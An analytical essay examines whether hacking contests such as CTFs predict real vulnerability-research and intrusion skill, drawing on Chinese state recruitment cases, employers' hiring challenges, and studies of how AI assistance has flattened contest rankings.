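The number of reports is an imperfect measure. In 2021, when Qihoo was sending Microsoft far fewer reports than before, its researchers found a flaw in Hyper-V that earned $200,000, the largest bounty Microsoft had ever paid. A simple count would give that flaw no more weight than a minor bug. Counts also depend on how a discovery is defined. Bolean Technology, a company founded by two former AAA players, advertises more than 1,000 discovered vulnerabilities but calls only 66 of them original, probably meaning that they were previously unknown. A study of champions' careers would reach different conclusions depending on whether it counted flaws, bounties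 or original discoveries.

An employer whose results depend on one or two people needs a test that can identify the very best. If contest scores and research output were jointly normal with a correlation of 0.33, the revised figure for work samples, about 23% of the top tenth in the contest would also be in the top tenth for research output, compared with 10% of people picked at random.

### The champions who are missing

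When the group Order of the Overflow proposed to run the DEF CON CTF, it described the contest as a weather vane that points out the top hackers of each period, and named Geohot and Loki as examples. Hundreds of other people had played in the finals by then, and the examples of two famous winners don't show what became of the rest.

Accounts of careers nearly always suffer from survivorship bias. People who make important discoveries get prizes, profiles and invitations to speak, while a finalist who went on to maintain a bank's firewalls or left computing to teach gets none of these. Benincasa describes what "the most distinguished" former players did. That was reasonable for a study of who influenced Chinese hacking, but players chosen this way have distinguished careers almost by definition. He follows fewer than a dozen people individually, though CTFtime lists between 20 and slightly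 over 40 members in any one year for each of the three university teams he examined. That is roughly 60 to 120 people in all, before counting those who joined later.

In a hypothetical class of 1,000 computer science graduates, 100 reached a CTF final, and four of those 100 became leading vulnerability researchers. To tell whether finalists were more likely to become leading researchers, we would also need to know how many of the other 900 graduates did.

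| | Became leading researchers | Did something else |
|---|---|---|
| 100 CTF finalists | 4 | 96 |
| 900 classmates, if contests predict success | 9 | 891 |
| 900 classmates, if they do not | 36 | 864 |

Suppose a class of 1,000 graduates included 100 contest finalists, four of whom became famous as leading researchers. If 9 of the other 900 graduates also became leading researchers, finalists were four times as likely to succeed as their classmates (4% against 1%). If 36 of them did, finalists had no advantage. Someone who knows only the four success stories can't tell which case is true. Contests can also be useful for hiring even when most finalists have ordinary careers. In the first case, an employer looking for future leading researchers would have been right to prefer finalists, although 96% of finalists didn't become one. The correlation between reaching a final and becoming a leading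 researcher was only 0.08 in that case, mainly because so few people reached the top by any route.

Contest players need to be compared with similar people. Players at Tsinghua and Zhejiang had already passed some of China's most competitive university admissions, and Blue Lotus at first had room for only one or two new members a year. They would probably have had better careers than the average programmer even without entering a contest. If a roster showed that a third of them became researchers, that share would need to be compared with the share among classmates with similar grades, ideally including students who tried to join the team and failed.

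A full roster of past finalists would fill in the top row of the table by showing how many went into vulnerability research, how many of those found anything important, and how many did other work or disappeared from public view. It would also need to record each person's job at the time of the contest, to separate players who later became researchers from those who already were. Nobody appears to have published such a roster, and compiling one would be laborious because players mostly use nicknames and teams change often. It would probably understate how many succeeded, since some finalists who seem to have left the field would be doing secret work for a government.

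To fill the bottom rows, researchers would need to start with people who find flaws and ask which of them had competed in contests. CERT/CC, which coordinates the reporting of vulnerabilities, says that almost anyone can find one, including academics, open-source developers and system administrators who stumble on a flaw while fixing something else. A survey could include a question about contests, but surveying only finders would not be enough. Fang (2014), in *Discovering Vulnerabilities In The Wild*, collected 127 responses from people who had reported three common kinds of flaw. All of them had succeeded at least once, as had the hackers in most interview studies, so such research can show how successful people work but not how many others used the same methods and found nothing.

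A player can excel in hacking contests without being able to do an exploit writer's job. Tristan Hume, a programmer, joined the team Samurai in 2018 to learn more about security. The team won that year's DEF CON qualifying round, and Hume's *Winning the DEF CON Quals CTF!* (2018) describes how he solved three of the problems mostly by himself, including the least-solved problem in the contest. Yet in *DEF CON 26 CTF Writeups* (2018), Hume says that he entered the final with a little reverse engineering experience and no skill at developing exploits. He found that he could contribute most to the king-of-the-hill tasks, which involved more programming.

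Finalists' results also vary widely. Friendly Maltese Citizens came 8th of 12 in 2025, two places higher than the year before, according to a team member's article for the security company SRLabs, *Competing at the DEF CON CTF Finals 2025* (2025). If members of 8th-place teams later found as many flaws as members of winning teams, reaching the final would help predict professional skill but the final ranking would not. An employer choosing between two finalists would learn most from comparing teammates, to see whether those who solved the hardest problems later found more flaws. That requires a record of who solved each problem, which organisers could start keeping at the next contest.

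## Recruitment from contests for state operations

A government that breaks into foreign networks needs some people to find software flaws, others to get into the networks and stay there unnoticed, and others to make sense of what they steal. China recruits for this work from a large system of hacking contests. Outsiders know a good deal about this recruitment because organisers advertise the contests, and because leaks and criminal charges have exposed some of the people who carry out Chinese operations.

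### The 2018 notice and China's contests

In June 2018, the Communist Party's Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission and the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, issued a joint notice on hacking contests. According to Cary and Benincasa, hackers had to apply to the ministry before travelling to contests abroad, and any flaws found had to go to "public security and other relevant departments". The notice also banned large prizes, although the Tianfu Cup and other important exploit contests ignored the ban. It ended by encouraging ministries to promote contests, which the two researchers consider its most influential clause.

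By one count, China has held 129 different contests since 2004. Of these, 54 recur every year: 51 CTFs, two exploit contests and one combining both. The sponsors include the ministries responsible for education, industry, policing and state security, as well as the People's Liberation Army (PLA), and contests often have more than one sponsor. The notice probably steered this growth more than it caused it. Most of the contests appeared after Chinese teams began to do well abroad in 2013 and 2014, and the annual number stayed between about 37 and 56 from 2017 to 2023.

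Most of the recurring contests attract between a few hundred and 2,000 entrants a year. The ten largest together draw more than 100,000 entries. The biggest is the Wangding Cup. For the year with its highest turnout, Cary and Benincasa give a figure of more than 35,000 participants in one passage and more than 50,000 in another.

These figures count entries, so a student who competes two years in a row is counted twice. When organisers published only the number of teams, the researchers assumed four members each, and they filled in missing years with averages. The totals show that contests are a normal part of studying security in China, but they can't be used to estimate how many skilled hackers the country has or how many work for the state.

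### Routes into universities, companies and agencies

Several contests have links to agencies that carry out espionage or policing, and they differ in what they offer successful entrants.

| Contest | State body behind it | What successful entrants can expect |
|---|---|---|
| Information Security Ironman Triathlon | Ministry of State Security, Ministry of Education | Entry in a national talent database |
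| Wangding Cup | Ministry of Public Security | Consideration for a national talent programme |
| CTFWar | Ministry of State Security | A lasting online profile that recruiters could search |
| Qiang Wang Cup | A PLA university | Large prizes, but no known recruitment scheme |

The Ironman Triathlon is the best documented of these contests. A bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's main intelligence agency, founded it with the Ministry of Education in 2016. More than 300 universities took part in 2024. The contest has three parts, which cover personal devices, a company network that students must test and defend, and the analysis of security incidents. These tasks cover more of an operator's work than jeopardy puzzles do.

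After the first triathlon, the organisers chose 90 students for a closed three-month training camp. The students took an examination at the end, and a committee recommended some of them to companies in a trade association. If these students later did well, their employers could not tell how much was due to the contest result, the training, the examination or the committee's judgment.

The National Cybersecurity Talent Database has included semi-finalist teams since 2024. Cary and Benincasa found few mentions of it online, which would be odd if it existed to help private companies hire. They suspect that the government keeps it for its own use or that the project never got started.

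CTFWar's website records each user's contest history, skills and points. A recruiter with access could follow a person's progress over several years, which is far more informative than one team's ranking. This is an inference from how the site works, and the researchers do not identify anyone whom the ministry hired through it. They also found no formal recruitment scheme at the Qiang Wang Cup, though they doubt that the army would neglect to recruit there. Teams from military institutions often reach the final, and the army does not need to recruit players from its own universities.

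CHOICE's *An Inside Look at China's Hacking Competitions*, a short version of the study, reports that successful entrants frequently enter talent databases or receive offers from prestigious employers. It gives no numbers, and the researchers did not track the entrants after they were hired.

Intelligence services can also use contests to meet people whose scores hardly matter to them. An American student called Matt told Cary and Benincasa about travelling to China for RealWorldCTF, a contest that attracts foreign teams. After the first day, two women, one of whom he recognised as a member of the contest's staff, bought dinner for him and three other players, then asked him for his contact details. Someone later sent an image file to his number. He never opened it, and he deleted the number from his account. Cary and Benincasa regard this as an approach by Chinese intelligence, although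 the women never said whom they worked for. Nothing in Matt's story suggests that they chose him for his results.

### A contest that may have used real targets

The Zhujian Cup, first held over New Year's Eve 2023, may have been used to attack a real target as well as to recruit. About 200 students from 29 universities took part at Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does defence research. Before competing, they filled in a form about their politics and their relatives. They also promised to keep the target system running, to delete any data they took and any backdoors they installed, and to tell nobody about the task.

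An ordinary CTF needs none of this, because players attack a practice network with nothing worth stealing. Cary and Benincasa therefore suspect that the students attacked a real intelligence target. They also note that none of the sponsors was known for supplying practice networks and that no participant has published an account of the contest, though players normally do.

If they are right, the Zhujian Cup was a work sample of a state operation, and the organisers could have seen who was able to enter a live network, take data and leave without disrupting it. However, the researchers acknowledge they have no conclusive proof. The same promises would also make sense if the students were attacking a Chinese organisation that had agreed to the test, which would make the contest closer to a penetration test. Either way, only the organisers know how the students performed.

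### Contest teams and contractors

In his ETH Zurich study, Benincasa divides the hackers who support Chinese operations into two groups. The first is elite researchers, who compete in exploit contests such as Pwn2Own and the Tianfu Cup and report flaws to Western companies. Many of them work for companies that supply flaws to the Ministry of State Security, but there is usually no clear evidence that they took part in intrusions. The second group is contractors, who carry out the intrusions. According to Benincasa, they have not competed in hacking contests and seldom report flaws to Western companies. They became known through leaks, American criminal charges and the work of Intrusion Truth, an anonymous group that exposes Chinese hackers.

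The Chinese state connects hacking contests to its operations by collecting the flaws that researchers find. Since September 2021, organisations doing business in China have had to report newly discovered flaws to the authorities within 48 hours. Files leaked from the contractor i-Soon describe how security agencies collected flaws from the Tianfu Cup and passed them to their provincial branches, which gave them to contractors. A contest winner can therefore contribute to an operation without joining an agency, breaking into a network or knowing about the operation.

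This division could have arisen even if the same people would excel at both jobs, so it does not show that contest skill and operating skill are different. Benincasa considers a narrower idea, that the contractors may be less proficient at attacking Apple, Google and Microsoft products, and calls the evidence for it "rather thin".

Secrecy is one possible reason. In a later article, Benincasa describes the contractors as avoiding prominent contests. People who break into foreign ministries have good reason not to compete in public, and someone who never competes has no score rather than a low one. Money may also matter, since a researcher who can earn large bounties legally has little reason to take a contractor's risks.

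The difference between the two groups also looks larger than it is because of how they became known. Researchers become known by winning contests, and contractors when someone leaks their files or charges them with a crime. CTF players mostly use nicknames, so a contractor who had spent years on a student team could easily appear to have no contest history.

Exploit contests are also so small that few people in any job will have entered one. Intrusion Truth has named just over 30 Chinese operators. If one skilled Chinese hacker in 100 had competed at Pwn2Own or the Tianfu Cup, and contest experience made no difference to who becomes an operator, there would be a 74% chance that none of 30 operators had competed. Even if one in 20 had competed, the chance would be 21%. Finding no competitors among the 30 would therefore be weak evidence that operators need different skills.

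At least one person appears to have both competed in hacking contests and carried out a real attack. In December 2024, the United States sanctioned the company Sichuan Silence and its employee Guan Tianfeng (U.S. Department of the Treasury, *Treasury Sanctions Cybersecurity Company Involved in Compromise of Firewall Products*, 2024). According to the announcement, as reprinted by Compliance Alliance, Guan competed for the company in cybersecurity tournaments, posted newly discovered exploits on online forums, and was responsible for a mass break-in to firewalls in April 2020. *US Sanctions Chinese Cybersecurity Firm for 2020 Ransomware Attack* (Jackson, 2024) reports that Guan discovered and exploited the flaw in the firewalls, which were made by the British company Sophos.

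Guan's case shows that the division has exceptions, but it is weaker evidence that contest players make good operators. The announcement gives no tournament results, and at least one victim detected the break-in before the attackers could do serious damage, which would be a failure for an espionage service.

The division suggests that contractors who get exploits from the state can carry out important intrusions without being able to find new flaws themselves. An agency that hired operators only from the Pwn2Own scoreboard would require a skill that many of them might seldom use.

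A change in the targets used at Chinese contests may weaken the link with foreign espionage. According to Insurance Journal (2025), the targets now include Chinese electric vehicles, phones and computers as well as foreign products. Finding a flaw in a Chinese phone prepares someone less directly for breaking into an American company, though much of the method would carry over.

### Yu Yang and Qiu Daibing

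Two men whose companies have links to Salt Typhoon, a major espionage campaign, seem to have won prizes in a student contest 13 years before investigators named those companies. Salt Typhoon is one of several overlapping names that the Australian Cyber Security Centre lists in a joint advisory on Chinese state-sponsored hacking. According to *Malicious Apprentice*, an analysis by the American security company SentinelOne, the attackers broke into more than 80 telecommunications companies. They collected calls and texts between American presidential candidates and their staff, and got into the systems that telephone companies use for court-ordered wiretaps.

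The advisory named several Chinese companies. Company records show that Yu Yang owns 55% of one of them, Beijing Huanyu Tianqiong, and that Qiu Daibing holds the other 45% through another company. Yu also owns half of Sichuan Zhixin Ruijie, which is also linked to the campaign. The two men filed patents together.

SentinelOne found the same two names among the prizewinners of the 2012 Cisco Network Academy Cup, a contest for students in the American manufacturer's networking courses. Both represented Southwest Petroleum University, but on different teams. Yu's team came second in Sichuan province, while Qiu's team won there and came third in the national final.

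To find out whether this was a coincidence, SentinelOne estimated how many people are called Qiu Daibing. About 0.27% of the Chinese population have the surname, and about 0.000845% have the first name. SentinelOne multiplied the two and arrived at 0.000228% of the population, or about 3,194 people. This is 100 times too high, because it treats the product of two percentages as a percentage without dividing by 100:

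0.0027 × 0.00000845 × 1.4 billion people ≈ 32 people

The correct figure strengthens the identification but still leaves about 32 people who could be the company's owner. It is also right only if parents named Qiu choose the name Daibing as often as other parents do. SentinelOne left Yu Yang out of the calculation because the name is so common.

The pairing of the names is better evidence. Two people named Qiu Daibing and Yu Yang attended the same university in Sichuan and won prizes in the same networking contest. Later, two people with those names owned a network technology company together and had other business interests in Sichuan. If this is a coincidence, two different pairs of people with the same names share a province and a profession.

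Qiu's LinkedIn profile adds some support. It lists Southwest Petroleum University, but gives his employer as Ruijie Network Company, a much larger business than Yu's Sichuan Zhixin Ruijie. SentinelOne guesses that Qiu worked for Yu's company and chose the closest match LinkedIn offered, but he may have worked for the larger company. SentinelOne concludes that the owners and the prizewinners are "almost certainly" the same men, which seems reasonable even without the guess about LinkedIn.

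The two men's role in the intrusions is less certain. SentinelOne writes that they hacked the telecommunications companies through their work at these firms. Shareholdings and patents show that they owned the firms and did technical work together. These records don't show whether they broke into the networks themselves, supervised others who did, or supplied tools.

The contest also tested networking rather than hacking. Cisco's courses teach people to set up and run networks, so a prize was evidence of networking knowledge, much like a good score on one of the military's knowledge tests. That knowledge was unusually relevant in this case because the courses covered Cisco's router software and firewalls, which Salt Typhoon later exploited, and knowing how to configure a router makes it easier to work out how to misuse it.

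SentinelOne concludes from the story that employers should give more weight to demonstrated skill. The education ministry's evaluators gave the university's computer science degree a C−, their lowest grade, so a recruiter who relied on the university's reputation might have overlooked both men. The advice may be sound, but the two men are poor evidence for it, since investigators noticed them because of what they did later. Cisco's academy has trained more than 200,000 students in China, and SentinelOne itself says the vast majority do not attack Cisco's products.

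There is also no sign that the prizes led to the men's recruitment. The men went on to own companies, which an agency may have hired without knowing about the contest.

### APT40, i-Soon and Tan Dailin

Evidence of recruitment is stronger in the case of APT40, the name security companies use for a group of hackers working for the Ministry of State Security's branch in Hainan. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Chinese Nationals Working with the Ministry of State Security Charged* accuses three intelligence officers and a hacker, Wu Shurong, of intrusions into companies, universities and governments between 2011 and 2018. It alleges that staff and professors at universities in Hainan and elsewhere helped the ministry find hackers and linguists, and that one university in Hainan helped run the front company that employed them, including its payroll.

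Cary and Benincasa, relying on work by Intrusion Truth, write that hacking competitions at Hainan University were used to find flaws and recruit students. The prosecutors' announcement does not mention contests. SC Media reported that Intrusion Truth traced a telephone number in one of the front company's job advertisements to a computer science professor at the university. The group also linked 13 front companies to the professor, a former PLA officer, and found that one of them operated from the university library. American charges have supported several of the group's findings, including that recruitment took place through universities, but its account of the contests has less independent support.

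The charges give an unusually detailed picture of the work such recruits did. According to the prosecutors, the hackers:

- invented people with convincing online profiles and used them to send emails with links to imitation websites
- used stolen passwords from one organisation to deceive or break into others
- moved through networks and collected administrators' passwords
- hid malicious software and stolen data inside other files on GitHub, a site where programmers share code
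- uploaded stolen data to Dropbox so that it looked like an employee's normal use of the service.

A good CTF player would probably learn some of this quickly, especially how to hide data inside other files, a popular type of puzzle. But jeopardy contests seldom involve deceiving people, and they don't reward players for disguising theft as ordinary office activity. The front company also needed linguists, whom a hacking contest would not identify. The Financial Times reported that the Hainan bureau hired students to translate stolen documents.

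i-Soon, the Shanghai contractor whose internal files appeared online in February 2024, had contracts that covered eight years and named targets in at least 20 foreign governments and territories. Benincasa found that the company had built a CTF platform to train its staff and had set up a contest, the Anxun Cup, to attract skilled people. It was also the main sponsor of a 2023 contest organised by a team that had won the DEF CON CTF.

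This blurs the line between contest players and contractors. Staff at i-Soon may never have entered Pwn2Own, but at least some of them practised on CTF puzzles. Their managers presumably paid for the platform because they believed it improved employees' work, and they were better placed than most people to judge. However, the platform is evidence that contests teach skills and the Anxun Cup is evidence that they attract recruits, but neither shows that contest results predict professional skill. Benincasa reports no comparison from the leak between employees' results on the platform and their results in operations.

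Another company, Beijing Integrity Tech, may hold even better data. It runs the practice networks for at least 26 of China's recurring CTFs, including the Wangding and Qiang Wang Cups, and such networks can record every command a player types. In September 2024, the FBI announced that it had seized control of a network of hijacked devices that the company was running. The network had included more than 260,000 devices that June, and American agencies linked it to Flax Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group. If Integrity Tech has hired any of the players for its operations, it could compare how they attacked in the contest with how they later attacked real targets.

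American prosecutors linked Tan Dailin and four other hackers to the group APT41 in charges made public in 2020. According to an Intrusion Truth article reposted by Malware News, his hacking techniques attracted attention while he was at university in Sichuan, and the PLA then trained him. He also helped to found a hacking group whose other members were current or former students. His later work therefore reflects his early talent, his military training and years of practice with the group, and it is hard to separate their effects. The same problem affects almost any account of a recruit's success, because agencies usually train the talented students they spot.

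### American, Russian and British contests

Other countries also recruit through contests, but their best-known schemes place different demands on players. The US National Security Agency (NSA) runs the Codebreaker Challenge, which gives university students a series of increasingly difficult tasks based on a fictional version of the agency's work. Students have months to finish, so the challenge rewards persistence more than a weekend CTF does. The story connecting the tasks also makes the challenge closer to a sample of the job, although the agency still decides what students will find.

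The President's Cup is open only to people who already work for the US government, including members of the armed forces. It can help agencies identify and reward good staff, but it doesn't recruit new ones.

In 2011, Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, published a coded puzzle online that led solvers to a page inviting them to apply for a job. Some people found the page with a search engine instead. This did little harm, because applicants still had to go through the normal selection process. The puzzle mainly advertised the jobs to people who enjoy puzzles, so it hardly mattered whether it could rank them by skill.

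The Russian evidence is an accusation the US Treasury made in April 2021, when it imposed sanctions on the security company Positive Technologies. The Treasury alleged that two Russian intelligence services, the FSB and the GRU, used the company's large conventions to recruit. The company rejected the accusations against it. Its main convention, Positive Hack Days, includes talks and many chances to meet people as well as hacking contests. Recruiters could find candidates there without looking at contest results, as the women who approached Matt in China may have done.

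### Why states might recruit from contests that predict little

Governments have reasons to run contests even if scores are weak predictors of who will be a good operator. Cary and Benincasa list benefits for China that don't depend on such predictions, including collecting newly discovered flaws, learning attack methods by watching the players, interesting school pupils in the subject and keeping professionals in practice.

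A weak test can also be worthwhile when there are many entrants. Suppose a ministry could recruit the top 1% of 35,000 entrants, or 350 people, and contest scores had a correlation of only 0.2 with performance as an operator. Under a joint normal distribution, the recruits would on average perform about 0.53 standard deviations better than the average entrant. A company that used the same test to choose the best of five applicants would gain only about 0.23 standard deviations. To get its result, the ministry would need individual scores, which team contests don't normally provide, and the best players would have to agree to work for it.

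The success of Chinese operations is not evidence that contest results predict professional skill either. Benincasa notes that Chinese state hackers have exploited more previously unknown flaws than those of any other country, but he leaves open whether their effectiveness comes partly from their victims' poor security. A large budget, a steady supply of exploits and poorly secured targets could make average operators look highly skilled.

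An agency that wanted to know whether contest winners perform better would need to compare them with colleagues hired in other ways. The President's Cup gives the United States a good way to do this, because its individual tracks produce personal scores and every entrant already has a government job in which someone assesses their work. With about 85 entrants in offensive jobs, an agency would have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 between contest scores and job assessments. It could publish the correlation without naming anyone or describing any operations.

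## How employers use contest results, and what AI assistance does to them

Private companies also use hacking contests to find staff. Some sponsor them to meet possible recruits, some give credit for contest results on a CV, and some set applicants a private hacking challenge.

A company that sponsors a contest to find recruits hardly needs the ranking to be accurate. If it meets 20 keen players at a final, it can interview all of them, so it matters little if the best one finished eighth. Ilia Kolochenko, writing as chief executive of the security-testing company High-Tech Bridge, quotes a partner at PwC Switzerland who says the firm sponsors a Swiss contest to find and recruit talent. In *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund*, Debono (2026) writes that the team at the security company OtterSec would not exist without CTFs.

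A recruiter who gives credit for a contest ranking on a CV relies heavily on that ranking, usually without knowing which puzzles the applicant solved. An employer that sets a private challenge can choose tasks that resemble its own work, see what each applicant did, and ask about it afterwards. In ISC2's *Cybersecurity Hiring Trends Report* (2025), 84% of hiring managers said their organisations gave entry-level and junior applicants some kind of skills test. The share that set hacking challenges is probably lower, because the figure covers every kind of security job.

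### A website about mushrooms

Silent Signal, a Hungarian firm of about 20 people, used nearly the same private challenge for nine years and hired 14 penetration testers in that time. Its *Story of a Pentester Recruitment 2025* (2025) explains what the firm learned from each stage. Applicants chose a 72-hour period in which to test a website about mushrooms and write a report as if for a client. The firm made the period longer than necessary so that people could fit the work around jobs, studies and families.

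The website resembled a CTF web puzzle, but it had several flaws and no flag. One page displayed text from the web address without making it safe, so an attacker could run code in a visitor's browser. A filter blocked the obvious attacks, and about half the applicants got past it. The site also let visitors alter its database commands, but another filter rejected requests that named the user accounts table in the usual place, so applicants had to name it in a different part of the command.

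Two thirds of the applicants who submitted a report and held the OSCP, a certificate whose exam involves breaking into practice machines, did not get that far. Silent Signal doesn't say how many people this was or how applicants without the certificate did, so the figure can't show that the certificate is useless. But it suggests that success on practice machines doesn't guarantee success on a simple, realistic website.

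Anyone who stopped after reading the passwords missed another flaw in how the site recorded visitors' network addresses. The instructions asked for as many flaws as possible, so the challenge tested thoroughness as well as ingenuity.

The firm learned things from the report that a scoring site would not record. Some applicants claimed that the site they were testing had a memory-corruption flaw just because long requests produced error messages, and the firm eventually rejected anyone who did this. It also heavily penalized attacks outside the permitted scope. It never rejected anyone for poor documentation, but noticed that clearer reports tended to contain more complete findings.

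In the interview, one interviewer played the chief executive of the mushroom database, and the applicant had to explain how serious the first flaw was. The site had no logins, so a common textbook answer, that such a flaw lets attackers take over users' logged-in sessions, did not apply. Most applicants, including some with years of experience, judged severity by gut feeling. The firm treated judging severity as a skill it could teach.

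The interviews also showed that some people had done well on the challenge without understanding how the web works. Many were uneasy when asked about the same-origin policy, the browser rule that stops one site from reading another's data. Silent Signal says the challenge's failure to filter out such people was perhaps the hardest lesson of the exercise. Since the challenge had changed little, earlier applicants may also have helped some later ones.

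None of these stages shows how someone behaves in the third week of a dull project or on a live network. The firm calls the challenge much more successful than its predecessor but doesn't report how the 14 recruits performed. Even with those records, 14 people would be too few to measure a correlation. An observed correlation of 0.33 would have a 95% confidence interval of about −0.24 to 0.73.

*Our Offensive Security Hiring Process* (Rediboim, 2021) describes how Control Gap tests applicants. The firm puts a web puzzle online for anyone to try, then discusses the applicant's approach. Applicants next take a timed test on a private machine and write a full report. The firm built its own machine because people had already published solutions to most of the machines on Hack The Box, a commercial practice platform.

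Doyensec gives job applicants two hours to find flaws in source code and, later, four hours to test a website. *Recruiting Security Researchers Remotely* (Swidniak, 2022) describes how the firm then asks applicants about their mistakes to learn whether they came from a lack of knowledge or from time pressure. A contest score does not separate these causes. Swidniak suggests capture-the-flag contests (CTFs) only as preparation for the website test.

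### What employers say they want

In December 2024, ISC2 surveyed 929 managers in six countries about hiring entry-level and junior staff. Of these managers, 47% considered certificates critical, 44% IT experience and 43% relevant education. SANS's *The Evolving Cyber Workforce* (2026) draws on 947 respondents worldwide. According to Intelligent CISO's article on that survey, technical capability was the leading hiring criterion (55%), ahead of experience (46%), attitude (37%) and aptitude (34%), with academic degrees last (17%).

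The main findings of these two surveys do not cover contests. Employers might count a good contest result towards technical capability or aptitude, but the figures cannot show how much. Both organisations also sell certificates, so they have an interest in findings that favour certificates. Employers' stated requirements may also differ from how they actually hire. In the ISC2 survey, for example, 38% of managers said they required entry-level applicants to hold an auditing certificate that takes at least five years of professional experience to earn.

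Kolochenko would "definitely prefer an experienced penetration tester to a CTF champion", though he would count contest experience as an advantage between otherwise equal applicants. He describes contest players who broke into a server through one flaw but left simple database flaws out of the report, and others who attacked the wrong systems and whose clients were about to sue. His company sold penetration tests, so it benefited if customers believed that talented students could not replace its staff. He also chose his examples to make a point, and Silent Signal found that experienced testers make similar mistakes.

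Kolochenko's preference is reasonable even if contest scores predict performance well, because an experienced tester has already done the job. But an employer filling a junior post can seldom choose an experienced tester. It may be comparing a graduate who won contests with one who did not, and under Kolochenko's rule it would choose the winner.

### Applicants without credentials

The case for counting contest results is strongest for people who have no other way to show their ability. Volkis, an Australian testing firm, asks in its *Hiring guidelines* whether applicants have written code in their own time, taught others, kept a blog, or taken part in bug bounties or CTFs. It considers such efforts particularly important for entry-level applicants and people without experience. The firm treats a contest as a sign of interest, so taking part may matter as much as the score.

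Published work can also give applicants an opening. SpecterOps, a red-teaming company, looks for blog posts, tools, course notes and small contributions to other people's software, according to Michael (2025) in *Life at SpecterOps Part II*. The account of its seven-step hiring process does not mention contest results. An interviewer can read published work and ask the author about it, which is an advantage over a contest ranking.

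Contests help entry-level applicants most, and these are the people employers have the least trouble finding. Only 4% of respondents to the SANS survey said entry-level staff were the hardest to recruit, compared with 23% for mid-level staff, 22% for senior staff and 27% for experts. Applicants at those higher levels have work that an employer can examine. At entry level, a contest result mainly helps an applicant stand out among a growing number of others. In the foreword to the ISC2 report, Dan Houser describes recruiters who receive more than 1,000 applications on the first day, many of them polished by AI.

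### When everyone solves everything

A contest result can help an applicant stand out only if it reflects the applicant's own skill, and AI assistance has made it a less reliable sign of that skill. Carnegie Mellon's picoCTF provides the longest record of this change. *Skill or Shortcut?* (Kearns, Jones and colleagues, 2026) analysed six years of its data.

| picoCTF result | 2021 | 2025 | 2026 |
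|---|---|---|---|
| Hard challenges solved by teams ranked 6th to 50th | 71% | 81% | 100% |
| Points between 1st and 50th place | 5,150 | 1,500 | 0 |
| Leading teams that finished everything within 24 hours | 0% | 0% | 18% |

In 2026, the top 50 of 2,978 teams solved every challenge. In 2019, only 13 of more than 18,000 teams did so, though the problems were different. An employer could not use the 2026 score to choose among the top 50 teams, because they all had the same one. The organisers ranked the teams by speed instead. The median time before somebody solved a hard challenge fell to five minutes, from about 40 the year before.

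Kearns and colleagues could not see which players used AI, so they inferred its use by ruling out other explanations. They say that the challenges were no easier and that leaked answers would have produced a later burst of solutions among weaker teams. They also reject the explanation that 2026 attracted better players. Newcomers did much better than in earlier years, but only 41% of players who returned after 2023 improved their position relative to the field, compared with 84% of earlier returners.

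This last argument is weak, because a stronger group of newcomers would push returning players down the rankings even if nobody used AI. The five-minute solutions are much better evidence, because an influx of talented students seems unlikely to have cut the solving time so sharply in one year.

Debono calls jeopardy contests "pay-to-win", arguing that their rankings increasingly measure how much AI computation a team can afford. He says AI gives weak players high scores and leaves differences only at the very top. *The CTF scene is dead* (2026), by a former winner of Australia's largest CTF, likewise concludes that the scoreboard no longer measures human skill cleanly.

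A Hack The Box contest for companies complicates that picture. According to Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (2026), 17 of the top 25 teams used AI agents, while most of the weaker teams did not. This does not prove that AI made the top teams better, because good teams may have been quicker to adopt it. But if strong players gain the most from AI, it could widen the differences between teams, at least until the puzzles become so easy that everyone gets full marks.

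An employer should look at the date of a contest result. A high picoCTF ranking from 2021 is some evidence of what a team could do with little help from AI. The same ranking from 2026 might reflect hacking skill, skill with AI, a larger budget, or all of these.

### Beginners who were good with AI

*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) is the study that looks most closely at how players use AI. At a 24-hour university contest with 17 new challenges, 41 of the 95 contestants agreed to take part. These participants reported their knowledge of security and their experience with AI, and used an AI assistant that recorded their conversations.

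Among participants with little CTF expertise but a lot of AI expertise, 64% achieved intermediate or high scores and 91% solved more than one challenge. Among those with little of either, 85% solved at most one. The researchers conclude that skill with AI can partly make up for limited security knowledge.

The percentages fit 7 and 10 people out of 11, a group so small that the 95% confidence interval for 7 out of 11 runs from about 35% to 85%. They are also hard to reconcile with the paper's other figures. The participant table lists 19 people with high CTF expertise and 19 with high AI expertise, and the paper reports that three people had high CTF expertise and low AI expertise. That leaves 16 with high expertise in both and only three with high AI expertise alone. Three people can't yield 64%, so the researchers must have used different definitions in different places or made an error.

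Tang and colleagues measured AI expertise by asking how many security challenges a person had solved with AI, and counted more than five as high. But anyone who has solved that many has practised on CTF-style problems, whatever they say about their own knowledge, so their good results may owe something to ordinary practice. The researchers also warn that some individual scores may include flags that teammates helped to find.

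The recorded conversations are more informative than the scores. Before the contest, most participants said they preferred to understand commands before running them. But they typically ran what the AI suggested and pasted back the output, with a median delay of 23 seconds, and rejected less than 1% of its suggested commands. Some of the weakest players kept asking the AI to solve the whole challenge. One complete beginner instead asked it to explain unfamiliar ideas, used the answers to plan the next step, and solved several challenges.

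That beginner would get the same score as someone who had pasted the puzzle into an AI assistant and got lucky, but an employer could easily tell them apart by reading their conversations with the assistant.

### How organisers have responded

Some organisers have banned AI. At the 2026 LakeCTF final, 80 players in ten teams competed for eight hours without it at EPFL, a Swiss university. One of the contest's founders told EPFL (2026) that everyone enjoyed being able to see real differences in skill and preparation. Scores ranged from 657 to 1,843. But the finalists had already qualified, and nobody ran the same final with AI, so the spread alone doesn't show that the ban made those differences easier to see.

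Bans are harder to enforce online. For the RITSEC contest, sylvie designed several puzzles that would take a competent person 20 to 30 minutes but an AI system almost no time (*ritsec 2026*, 2026). Teams that solved them suspiciously fast had to explain their work. The rules also required teams to submit each flag immediately, so they could not claim to have saved up several. The organisers of BYUCTF, another student contest, disqualified so many teams that they delayed the results for days, according to *We Had to Ban 65 CTF Teams* (2026).

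Other contests let players declare their AI use or compete on separate scoreboards with and without it. Separate scoreboards would let recruiters choose the result closest to the job. But cryptax, in *CTFs and AI*, points out that teams can cheat on separate scoreboards and lie in declarations. Players can also wait before submitting a flag, and AI can write the explanation that organisers ask for. An honour system that may work for a hobby works less well once a place on the "no AI" scoreboard helps people get jobs.

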